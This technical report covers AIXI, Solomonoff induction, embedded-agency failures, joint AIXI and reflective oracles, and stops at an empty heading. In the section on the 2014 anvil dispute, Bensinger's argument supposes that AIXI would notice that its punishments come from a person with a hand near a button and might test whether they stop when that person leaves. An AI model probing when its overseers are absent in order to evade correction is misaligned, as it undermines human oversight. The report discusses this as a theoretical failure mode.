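# Repairing AIXI or replacing it: reflective oracles, embedded agents and logical induction

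## What AIXI is and what it cannot represent

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced it in 2000. The agent acts in an unknown environment, receives observations and rewards, and at each step picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It calculates this expectation over every environment that a computer program can generate, giving more weight to simpler ones. No computer can run AIXI, but it serves as a standard of comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

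AIXI's definition places the agent outside its world. A real agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about, and that world may contain other agents as capable as it is. AIXI cannot represent either fact. Some researchers have kept AIXI's Bayesian machinery and changed what it can represent, while others have changed the definition of an agent or of rational belief. Readers need to know AIXI's parts, starting with its theory of prediction, to judge which response a given failure calls for.

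### Solomonoff's universal mixture

Data alone cannot determine what comes next. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example. An unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and a learner has seen that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19<sup>16</sup> functions that fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible values at 0. The identity function predicts 0 there, while a certain cubic polynomial, in arithmetic modulo 19, also fits the three points but predicts 9. A learner who favours the identity is therefore relying on a preference that did not come from the data. Bayesian reasoning expresses such a preference as a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any evidence is seen.

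Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s to derive the prior from the lengths of programs. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. It reads a given 3-bit program with probability 1/8 and a given 10-bit program with probability 1/1024. The probability that its output begins with the string $x$ is then

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

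Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and the sum runs over the programs that make $U$ print output beginning with $x$. Each program ends at the last bit $U$ has read when it finishes printing $x$. Strings with short programs get high probability. The predicted probability that symbol $a$ follows $x$ is $M(xa)/M(x)$.

Some programs print a few symbols and then either halt or run forever without printing more, so the probabilities of the one-symbol continuations of $x$ can add up to less than the probability of $x$. A function $\nu$ is a semimeasure if it gives the empty string at most 1 and satisfies $\nu(x) \geq \sum_a \nu(xa)$ for every $x$. If both hold with equality, $\nu$ is an ordinary probability measure. For example, if the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.3, the remaining 0.2 is the probability that nothing follows. One cannot exclude the programs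 that stop printing, because no algorithm can identify them all.

For the same reason no algorithm computes $M$ exactly, but there are degrees of being out of reach:

- A function is computable if a program returns its value, to any accuracy one asks for.
- It is lower semicomputable if a program produces estimates that only rise and that converge to the value. $M$ is of this kind. Run all programs in parallel, a little longer each round, and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever another one prints $x$.
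- It is limit computable if a program's estimates converge but may move both up and down, so that nobody can tell at any moment how close they are. The ratio $M(xa)/M(x)$ is of this kind, since its top and bottom both keep rising.

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable. Otherwise, there is no program that one could stop at any time for a provisional answer, and the ideal could not guide practical work.

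The same predictor has a second form, which carries over more easily to agents. List all lower semicomputable semimeasures and add them up with weights:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

The universal mixture is a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures $\nu$, which make up its hypothesis class. Each $\nu$ has weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. The mixture is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it belongs to its own hypothesis class. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) shows that universal mixtures and Solomonoff's program-based priors form exactly the same class.

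### Why the predictions converge

One distribution dominates another if it always gives at least a fixed positive fraction of the other's probability. A mixture dominates each of its members for a simple reason. The sum contains the term $w_\mu\,\mu(x)$, and no term is negative, so

$$\xi(x) \geq w_\mu\,\mu(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

For the program-based form, *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives the constant as $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $q$ is the code that makes $U$ simulate the machine that defines $\mu$.

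Convergence follows from this inequality. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that produces the data. A predictor's surprise at a symbol is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that symbol, so surprises add up along a sequence. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that the total surprise of $\xi$ exceeds that of $\mu$ by at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ bits, however long the sequence. If $\mu$ has prior weight 1/1024, this bound is ten bits. The expected excess at each step is never negative, because no predictor has lower expected surprise than the true distribution. Since these expected excesses have a finite sum, they must shrink towards zero, and so the forecasts of $\xi$ approach the true ones.

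*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. In this version, dominance implies that the largest gap between the probabilities $\xi$ and $\mu$ assign to any event in the whole remaining future goes to zero with probability one. The process need not be stationary. Convergence is also fast. If a predictor that knows $\mu$ makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most $E + O(\sqrt{E})$, according to a result of Hutter's that Leike and Hutter cite.

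All this requires $w_\mu > 0$, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. It means that the prior gives the truth some positive probability, however small. Without it, the inequality is empty and guarantees nothing, though the predictions may still be accurate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction may converge even on some processes that no program can generate.

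The main weakness is the choice of $U$. Switching to another universal machine changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translating program, but that constant can be large. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, and they list several philosophers who for this or other reasons reject Solomonoff induction as a gold standard. They propose measuring length relative to the information a learner already has. In pure prediction, a bad machine adds only a finite number of errors, but it can do much more harm to an agent that acts.

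### From prediction to action

AIXI extends Solomonoff's predictor to an agent whose actions affect what it observes. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $e_k$, made up of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. In chess, the reward might be +1 or −1 at the end of the game and 0 before then. A policy maps each history of actions and percepts to the next action.

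An environment is now a function $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$, the probability of the first $t$ percepts given the first $t$ actions. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which $\nu$ assigns no probabilities. Researchers call such a function a chronological conditional semimeasure. It is chronological because a percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones, and a semimeasure because the probabilities of the possible percepts may again sum to less than one. Meulemans and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the world ends, along with the agent.

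Averaging over environments gives a mixture $\xi$ as before, and each new percept shifts the weights by Bayes' rule. After history $h$, action $a$ and percept $e$,

$$w(\nu \mid hae) = w(\nu \mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e \mid h, a)}{\xi(e \mid h, a)}.$$

An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and its weight drops to zero if it ruled the percept out. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) uses the name only for the case where the class contains all lower semicomputable environments and the prior weights are $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

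Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line, for a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter $q$ stands for a program that takes the actions as input and prints percepts, and the last sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs that would print exactly this sequence of percepts in response to these actions. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end. Each $\sum_{o\,r}$ averages over what the environment might return in one cycle, and each $\max$ picks the best action for that cycle. They alternate in order of time, a scheme known as expectimax, because a later action may depend on an earlier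 percept. The $\arg\max$ returns the action with the highest score. Learning needs no separate term, because any program that would have printed different percepts up to cycle $k-1$ contributes nothing to the sum. Random environments need no separate treatment either, since a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has two levers and acts for two cycles. Its hypothesis class contains exactly three environments. Lever A gives a reward of 0.4 in all three, and lever B's reward differs among them.

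| Environment | Lever B pays | Prior weight | Weight after B pays 1 | Weight after B pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu_1$ | always 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 4/5 |
| $\nu_2$ | always 1 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| $\nu_3$ | 0 or 1, by a fair coin | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

Before any evidence, the mixture assigns a probability of 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 to B yielding a reward of 1. If B does, Bayes' rule divides each environment's share of that probability by 3/8, which gives the fourth column. The last column covers the other case, where each environment's share of the remaining 5/8 is divided by 5/8.

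With one cycle left, the agent would pull A, since its expected reward of 0.4 is higher than B's 0.375. With two cycles left, it pulls B. If B pays, the agent pulls it again, for an expected reward of 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. If B does not pay, the agent goes back to A for 0.4. This plan has an expected total reward of 0.375 + (3/8)(5/6) + (5/8)(0.4) = 0.9375. If the agent starts with A, it learns nothing and expects 0.8 in total. AIXI explores here without any special instruction because its expected reward already includes the value of information that will improve later choices.

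In a modified version of the example, a single pull of B in $\nu_1$ ends all reward permanently, and the agent can live for any number of cycles. Once it pulls B, it can expect at most 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375 reward per cycle, so it pulls A forever. Lever A gives the same reward in every environment, so the weights never change. If $\nu_2$ is the true environment, the agent forgoes 0.6 reward per cycle, even though it predicts the rewards from A perfectly. The convergence theorem covers only the consequences of the policy that the agent follows. Meulemans and colleagues call the general form of this problem a "dogmatic prior". For an unlucky choice of $U$, AIXI can keep following an arbitrary computable policy because deviating might bring eternal punishment, provided the policy's own reward is not too low.

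AIXI is thus optimal on average. According to Genewein and colleagues, no agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, but AIXI does not earn the most in every environment. The dogmatic trap comes from the prior and would remain even if the agent really were outside its world. The failures that follow have a different cause.

### Four failures

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is simulating him. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the same analogy and call such agents dualistic. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the environment it reasons about.

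AIXI lies outside its own hypothesis class. Its mixture is lower semicomputable, but its policy is not. Leike and Hutter proved that the policy is not even limit computable, although an almost optimal policy can be. An environment that contains a second AIXI therefore gets no prior weight, and the guarantee of convergence does not apply there.

AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the world. In the update rule above, the action appears only to the right of the conditioning bar, so AIXI never treats its own choice as evidence about which environment it is in. If it faced an exact copy of itself, it would infer nothing about the copy's choice from its own.

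AIXI cannot represent damage to its own computation. Each $\max$ in its formula assumes that the agent will still pick the best action at that cycle. Some environments in AIXI's class stop producing percepts or ignore the agent's actions, but none can change the rule that selects those actions. Therefore, none accurately describes an anvil falling on the computer that runs the agent.

Finally, AIXI assumes unlimited computation. It weighs every program and searches every possible future between one percept and the next action, while no time passes in the world. It is never unsure of a fact that follows from what it knows. The player in Demski and Garrabrant's example may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows how any given game would respond to any given button.

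### Repair and replacement

In this report, a repair is a change to AIXI that keeps its definition of rational choice as maximising expected reward under a Bayesian mixture, and alters only the hypothesis class, its weights or the input that the mixture receives. A replacement alters that definition by changing what counts as an agent, a choice or rational belief. Wyeth and Hutter make a similar distinction between direct modifications of AIXI and more drastic departures.

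Whether a change is a repair or a replacement does not depend on its size. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which Genewein and colleagues cite as a way to make AIXI computable, greatly changes what the agent can believe, but it is a repair because the agent still maximises expected reward under a mixture. Thompson sampling, a known remedy for a dogmatic prior, is a modest change in which the agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one. It is a replacement by the definition above, because the agent no longer picks the action with the highest expected reward under the mixture.

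Repairs are not always easy, either. Meulemans and colleagues explain why AIXI's absence from its own hypothesis class can't be fixed by piecemeal additions when two agents model each other. Adding the first agent's policy to the second agent's hypotheses changes the second agent's mixture and therefore its optimal policy. That new policy may be missing from the first agent's hypotheses, and adding it there repeats the problem. A repair needs a class that already contains the optimal agents defined over it.

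One change is hard to classify as a repair or a replacement. If the mixture predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts, only the input changes, and the instruction to maximise expected reward stays the same word for word. But the expected reward of an action now means something different, because the action has become evidence about the world.

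## Joint AIXI: predicting actions and percepts with one distribution

Critics of AIXI often illustrate its dualism with an anvil. Suppose AIXI runs on an impossibly powerful computer inside a robot that can lift an anvil over that computer. AIXI might drop the anvil to see what happens, since nothing in its definition connects the computer to its own thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised this "anvil problem", and his MIRI colleagues Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares argued in 2014 that experience alone would not fix it. Several AIXI specialists disagreed. The simplest patch is to let the mixture predict the agent's actions along with its percepts, but this runs into trouble because of the same mathematical feature that allows AIXI to expect its own death.

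### The dispute of 2014

In a dialogue in *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) has an imaginary defender of AIXI propose a scanner that reads the computer's transistors and adds their states to AIXI's percepts. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings but would still expect all its future actions to come from correct reasoning on intact memories, because its formula computes future actions that way. In Soares's example, AIXI might notice that the contents of its memory chips match its calculations, but it would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from flipping a bit in them.

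The defender then proposes that a human punish the robot by lowering its reward whenever it approaches something dangerous. Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn only about the dangers its trainers recognise. It would also notice that the punishments come from a person with a hand near a button, and it might test whether they stop when that person leaves.

Finally, the defender suggests adding programs that halt to the hypothesis class, so that AIXI can at least consider its own end. Bensinger replies that for any program that reproduces AIXI's experience so far and halts when the anvil lands, there is a simpler program, which AIXI's prior favors, that reproduces the same experience and keeps running. He attributes AIXI's mistake to this prior, unlike the mistake of a small child, who may get hurt because it has seen too little of the world.

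Bensinger posted anonymous replies from three AIXI researchers who had commented on drafts of the argument. One saw no real difference between the end of all percepts and an unchanging black screen with a fixed reward, which AIXI can certainly represent. This researcher added that any learner may drop an anvil on itself before it has learned that anvils do harm. The researcher also saw no special problem in damage to the computer. If a blow to the chip makes the robot perform action $a_2$ whenever AIXI selects $a_1$, the result is just another computable environment. A second researcher pointed out that AIXI's hypothesis class already contains programs that stop producing output, guessed that the right experience could make AIXI arbitrarily close to certain that it will die, and asked for a proof or a disproof.

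### What AIXI can believe about death

A later paper, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, supports the specialists' view that AIXI can represent death. It proves that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, an environment whose percepts stop is equivalent to one in which the agent enters a permanent state with reward zero. AIXI can therefore include death in its plans, but the value of death is always zero, whatever scale the designers choose for the other rewards. Death is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, but the best if the designers subtract 1 from every reward. In the second case, an agent that knows its environment will take any action that is certain to kill it.

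Survival also distorts AIXI's beliefs. If every cycle carries a 10% risk of death, each survival multiplies the weight of the true hypothesis by 0.9 relative to a hypothesis that is identical except that the agent never dies. After 44 cycles, this ratio has fallen to less than a hundredth of its initial value. Only death could count in favour of the true hypothesis, and the agent never observes its own death. In a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk on its actual path therefore goes to zero. Its estimate for untried actions need not change. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe, so it may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

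Bensinger's argument from simplicity is too strong. For Solomonoff's predictor $M$, the proof that the second researcher asked for already existed, and *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) includes a version of it. For a given number $n$, a procedure builds a string $z$ one bit at a time while a program computes improving lower estimates of $M$. Whenever the estimate for $z$ followed by one bit exceeds $2^{-n}$, the procedure appends the other bit. Each step discards more than $2^{-n}$ of probability, so there are fewer than $2^n$ steps. After the last step, the estimates for both continuations never exceed $2^{-n}$, so the procedure runs forever without adding another bit.

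At that point, the two continuations of $z$ have a combined probability of at most $2^{1-n}$. The probability of $z$ is much larger, at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$, because a program can print $z$ given only $n$, and $K(n)$ is at most about $2\log_2 n$. For large $n$, $M$ therefore assigns a probability close to 1, given $z$, that nothing more will follow. Bensinger assumed that a program needs extra bits for an instruction to halt. The program that prints $z$ has no such instruction; it gets stuck after printing $z$, and no program of comparable weight prints $z$ and continues.

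Such strings are contrived, though, and we learn little from them about a robot in a laboratory. Nobody has proved whether AIXI would drop the anvil. The specialists were right that AIXI can represent both its death and interference with its outputs, but it cannot represent its own choices as the product of hardware, as Bensinger and Soares argued. In the specialist's example, the damage changes $a_1$ into $a_2$ only after AIXI has chosen $a_1$ by flawless reasoning. If a blow made AIXI reason badly, its hypotheses could represent the effect only as interference with good choices.

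Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, later discussed the problem with Hutter. Wyeth summarises Hutter's view in a comment on Bensinger's essay: AIXI would see its own hand moving, just as people do, and would form a model of its hardware from what it saw. Wyeth traced their disagreement to an ambiguity about what AIXI does when its past actions are not the ones it planned. In the usual reading, it accepts those actions as given and plans from there. Wyeth's alternative agent recalculates what it would have done, so a mismatch with its observed movements can reveal tampering. Harmless experiments on its chip could then teach it that crushing the chip would permanently corrupt its actions.

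### One distribution for the whole history

Wyeth's alternative agent still does not predict its own actions. The most direct way to change this is to apply Solomonoff induction to the entire history, as if a single program had generated both the robot's movements and its camera images. Wyeth and Hutter found that researchers generally assumed, without a solid formal proof, that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, and they studied the joint version to see what they could prove.

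Their joint mixture assigns probabilities to complete sequences of actions and percepts:

$$\xi_{\text{joint}}(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)$$

The sum runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures on such sequences. An agent that has to choose also needs the probability of percepts given actions, so Wyeth and Hutter take only the predictions that the mixture makes at the percepts and multiply them:

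$$\xi_{\text{joint}}(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) := \prod_{i=1}^{t} \xi_{\text{joint}}(e_i \mid a_1e_1\ldots a_{i-1}e_{i-1}a_i)$$

Joint AIXI is the policy that maximises expected reward when this product replaces AIXI's mixture over environments.

The difference lies in how the weights change. In AIXI, only percepts shift the weights of hypotheses. In joint AIXI, an action $a$ after history $h$ shifts them too, before any percept arrives:

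$$w(\nu \mid ha) = w(\nu \mid h)\,\frac{\nu(a \mid h)}{\xi_{\text{joint}}(a \mid h)}$$

This is AIXI's update rule with an action in the percept's place.

Suppose a robot can press a lever or wait, and waiting always yields a reward of 0.6. The robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses about its factory. In factory S, robots press the lever 80% of the time and pressing yields 1. In factory D, they press it 20% of the time and pressing yields 0. An agent that treats its action as an input expects 0.5 from pressing, so it waits. Joint AIXI treats its action as evidence about which factory it is in. Pressing raises the weight of factory S to (0.5 × 0.8)/0.5 = 0.8, so joint AIXI expects 0.8 from pressing and presses.

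Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, whereas causal decision theory considers only the effects of an act. The inference is sound if robots of this design do behave differently in the two factories. If the link between pressing and payment exists only in the agent's prior, the agent gives up a guaranteed 0.6 for nothing. Joint AIXI is also short-sighted in one respect, because when predicting the next percept it ignores the actions it intends to take later.

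The two mixtures coincide, up to a constant factor, if every hypothesis pairs an independent policy with an independent environment and the weight of each pair is the product of their separate weights. An action is then evidence about the policy but not about the environment. All the new behaviour comes from hypotheses in which one process determines what both the agent and the environment do, and an embedded agent needs these hypotheses.

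These hypotheses give only limited help with the anvil problem. A program for the whole history can stop before a percept or before an action, and Meulemans and colleagues treat both cases as the end of the world, including the agent. But Joint AIXI's product contains only the factors for percepts, so when the agent evaluates an action it might take after the anvil lands, it conditions on having taken that action. This gives zero weight to any hypothesis in which the crushed computer never acts again. Likewise, the mixture may assign high probability to an overheated chip producing random actions, but the agent still plans as if it will choose the best one. Joint AIXI can therefore learn how its body affects its behaviour, but it doesn't use this knowledge to predict its own actions when it plans.

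### An environment that copies the action

Solomonoff induction is reliable if a computable distribution generates the whole sequence. For joint AIXI, this condition may fail even in a simple environment, because joint AIXI itself generates the actions in the sequence, and its policy need not be in its hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter had no useful guarantee about these actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

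In the simple test environment, the action is 0 or 1, there are no observations, and the reward equals the action. AIXI's own mixture learns this whatever the agent does because, by dominance, the total probability it assigns to the correct percepts never falls below the environment's prior weight.

The joint mixture has a weaker guarantee. It dominates distributions over whole histories, but the copying rule alone is not such a distribution because it gives no probabilities for the actions. Adding a policy, such as a coin flip for each action, makes it one. Dominance then ensures that the total surprise over actions and percepts exceeds one bit per action by at most a constant. If the joint mixture predicts the actions better than a coin would, this bound allows it to make mistakes about the percepts.

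Lattimore and colleagues had shown that such mistakes can occur. They were interested in classification, where a learner must predict the labels of images. The labels may follow a simple rule even if no computable process generates the images. In the simplest case, every even bit of a sequence repeats the odd bit before it, and the odd bits are arbitrary. A person would soon notice this pattern, but it had been an open question for six years whether Solomonoff induction would learn it.

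The predictor can fail. The proof joins together strings like $z$ above, each chosen so that the predictor strongly expects the sequence to end after it, and then writes every bit twice. Any program that prints part of the original sequence and then stops printing can be turned into one that prints the doubled version and stops between a bit and its copy. So for infinitely many bits, the predicted probability of the copy falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount.

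In Wyeth and Hutter's translation, the odd bits are actions and the even bits are percepts. For this action sequence, the joint mixture's total probability for the correct percepts goes to zero, because it is a product with infinitely many factors below some fixed number less than 1. AIXI's mixture stays above a positive constant on the same sequence, so the joint mixture does not dominate it. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate the joint mixture either, since treating actions as evidence should sometimes improve predictions.

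The failure is limited to the probability that no percept will come at all. The correct percept always keeps a probability above some positive constant, and the probability of the wrong percept goes to zero. If we interpret the missing probability as the probability of death, an agent that has seen its actions copied a million times may still repeatedly suspect that it will die after its next action.

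Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that avoids this failure. They turn each hypothesis about whole histories into an environment by keeping only its predictions of percepts, then average these environments, updating the weights only on percepts. This mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and the joint one. Its hypotheses may still link actions to percepts, but an action no longer counts as evidence for one hypothesis over another.

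### What normalisation restores

Since the lost probability goes to the end of the sequence, one can try to rule that outcome out. Solomonoff's normalisation rescales the predictions at every step so that they add up to 1:

$$\hat{\xi}(x \mid h) = \frac{\xi_{\text{joint}}(x \mid h)}{\sum_{x'} \xi_{\text{joint}}(x' \mid h)}$$

For example, if the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.1, normalising gives 5/6 and 1/6. Most results in the field hold with or without normalisation, but Lattimore and colleagues were surprised to find that the outcome here depends on it.

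A computable rule can look at the sequence so far and either predict the next bit or abstain. If such a rule makes infinitely many predictions and is never wrong, the normalised predictor's probability for the bits that the rule predicts goes to 1, even if the remaining bits are arbitrary.

The proof bounds the weight of the programs that would print a wrong bit. Because the rule is computable, one can run it alongside each of these programs and cut off the output at the first mistake. Each program then describes one finite string. The total weight of the descriptions of a given string is within a constant factor of the weight of programs that print exactly that string and halt. Along any infinite sequence, that weight becomes negligible compared with the weight of all programs whose output begins with the string, so the wrong bit's share goes to zero.

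Wyeth and Hutter derive their positive result from this. If a lower semicomputable environment is deterministic and never stops producing percepts, the normalised joint mixture predicts its percepts with probability approaching 1, whatever actions the agent takes. Percepts can be larger than single bits, since one can encode them in binary. Normalising does not make prediction less computable, because the conditional probabilities are only limit computable with or without it.

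AIXI's own mixture has the stronger guarantee, because its bound on total surprise also covers environments that involve chance. The proof for the normalised joint mixture gives no such bound and no rate of convergence. Nobody knows whether the result extends to environments with random percepts, but Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely that it does.

Normalisation also matters for the anvil problem, because it removes the belief in death that the specialists had defended. A mixture whose predictions always add up to 1 gives no probability to the history ending. Designers could restore the belief by adding an explicit death percept with reward zero, as *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* does for ordinary environments. Bensinger's objection would then return in a milder form, because the agent would have to predict a symbol it had never seen.

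### Whether the agent would produce the bad sequence

The negative result depends on an adversary who chooses the actions. In use, joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and nobody has shown that it would ever produce a sequence like the one in the proof. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

There is some reason to doubt that joint AIXI would fail in the copying environment. The best policy there is to choose 1 every time, which produces a history of all ones. The joint mixture gives weight to a short program that prints this history, so it soon predicts every percept almost perfectly. The same holds for any other computable pattern of actions, since a single program can generate both the actions and their copies. Only an incomputable sequence of actions can cause the failure, and the one in the proof is constructed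 by repeatedly favouring bits to which the predictor assigns low probability. A reward-seeking agent has no obvious reason to act this way. But this is not a proof, because nobody has shown that joint AIXI's own actions would follow a computable pattern, and the agent might settle on the wrong action for other reasons, such as a dogmatic prior.

Matching what is known about AIXI would require a proof that joint AIXI's predictions converge quickly on the histories it produces, in every lower semicomputable environment. Wyeth and Hutter's current results follow easily from the work on selected bits, and Wyeth expects that further advances in algorithmic information theory could strengthen them. They argue that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI shows that Hutter was right to build a separate mixture for environments originally. The worst-case assumption about actions is necessary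 only if the agent's policy may lie outside its hypothesis class, and reflective oracles offer a way to include the policy in that class.

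## Reflective oracles: how a program can consult a predictor of itself

Suppose a device predicts the output of any program, and any program may consult it. Someone writes a program that consults the device about its own output, then prints 0 if the prediction is 1 and 1 if the prediction is 0. The program can give the device its own code because a standard technique, quining, lets a program contain a full copy of itself. No fixed prediction of this program's output is correct. This is a diagonal argument, the kind of reasoning Alan Turing used to prove that no program can decide which programs halt.

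This argument applies to AIXI as soon as its world contains another agent as powerful as itself. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) use Matching Pennies as an example in *Reflective Oracles*. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code. If the first player chooses heads and the second can predict this, the second chooses tails. But if the first can predict that, it chooses tails too. No pair of choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly. If each player runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither program ever finishes.

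A more powerful deterministic predictor does not help. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given ordinary program halts, can be used to predict ordinary programs, but not programs that consult the oracle themselves. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same regress for universal prediction. A strong enough deterministic oracle makes the forecasts of Solomonoff's predictor computable. But hypotheses may then use that oracle too, and computing the best predictor for this larger class requires an even stronger oracle.

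Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, consider a weaker device that reports the output of any program that produces one, but may report anything about a program that runs forever. The contrarian program defeats this device too, because the program always gets an answer and always prints something.

Game theorists avoid the contradiction in Matching Pennies by letting players randomise. If both toss a fair coin, neither can gain by doing anything else. A reflective oracle applies the same idea to the predictor.

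### The definition

Let $T$ be a program that can toss coins and consult an oracle $O$. Given a string of bits $x$, it prints 1 with probability $\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x)$ and 0 with probability $\lambda_T^O(0 \mid x)$. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because $T$ may run forever.

A query to the oracle consists of a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a rational threshold $p$ between 0 and 1. It asks roughly whether $T$ prints 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. Its answer may be random, and $O(T,x,p)$ denotes the probability that it answers 1. Each call uses fresh randomness, so a machine that repeats a query may get a different answer.

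Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call an oracle reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

$$\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 1$$

$$\lambda_T^O(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 0$$

If $T$ always prints something, the second condition makes the answer no whenever the probability of a 1 is below $p$. When that probability is exactly $p$, neither condition applies and the oracle may answer yes with any probability.

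The conditions also give the oracle some freedom when $T$ may run forever. Suppose $T$ prints 0 with probability 0.5, prints 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5. It can answer either way for thresholds in between, and those answers determine how the remaining 0.2 is divided between 0 and 1.

Researchers use two versions of the definition, which differ only in how the oracle may answer inside this gap. Leike and colleagues let it randomise at any threshold there. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) require a single crossover point $q$ for each machine and input. Their oracle, which they call a step reflective oracle, answers yes below $q$ and no above it, and can randomise only at $q$ itself.

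In both versions, the oracle appears on both sides of each condition, because $T$'s output probabilities depend on the oracle's answers. The definition therefore provides a way to check whether the answers are consistent, but no method for finding them.

### Three machines worked by hand

Each of the following machines makes one query about itself, with an empty input and threshold 1/2. Let $a$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1.

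The contrarian machine prints the opposite of the answer, so it prints 1 with probability $1-a$. If $a$ were below 1/2, the machine would print 1 more than half the time, and the first condition would require $a = 1$. If $a$ were above 1/2, the machine would print 0 more than half the time, and the second condition would require $a = 0$. So $a$ must be 1/2. The machine then prints 1 exactly half the time, so neither condition applies and the oracle can answer at random.

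A second machine prints 1 with probability 0.8 if the answer is 0, and with probability 0.3 if the answer is 1. Overall, it prints 1 with probability

$$0.8(1-a) + 0.3a = 0.8 - 0.5a.$$

If $a < 0.6$, this probability exceeds 1/2, which would require $a = 1$. If $a > 0.6$, it falls below 1/2, which would require $a = 0$. Both cases are contradictory, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.6. The machine then prints 1 with probability 1/2, so the oracle's answer probability can differ from the machine's output probability.

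The third machine copies the oracle's answer, so it prints 1 with probability $a$. If $a$ is above 1/2, then $a$ must be 1, and if $a$ is below 1/2, then $a$ must be 0. The conditions therefore allow $a$ to be 0, 1/2 or 1, and each value occurs in some complete reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one can fix the answers to any set of queries in advance and still find an oracle that meets the conditions on all other queries. If the fixed answers are consistent and concern machines that ask only about one another, the whole oracle is reflective.

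The oracle has even more freedom with a machine that runs forever without consulting it, since any answers about that machine are acceptable. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable with the help of some reflective oracle. No single oracle works for all of them, because there are more distributions than programs. Results about "a reflective oracle" therefore concern a large family of oracles, and programs can reason about one another in this way only if they all consult the same one.

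### Why such an oracle exists

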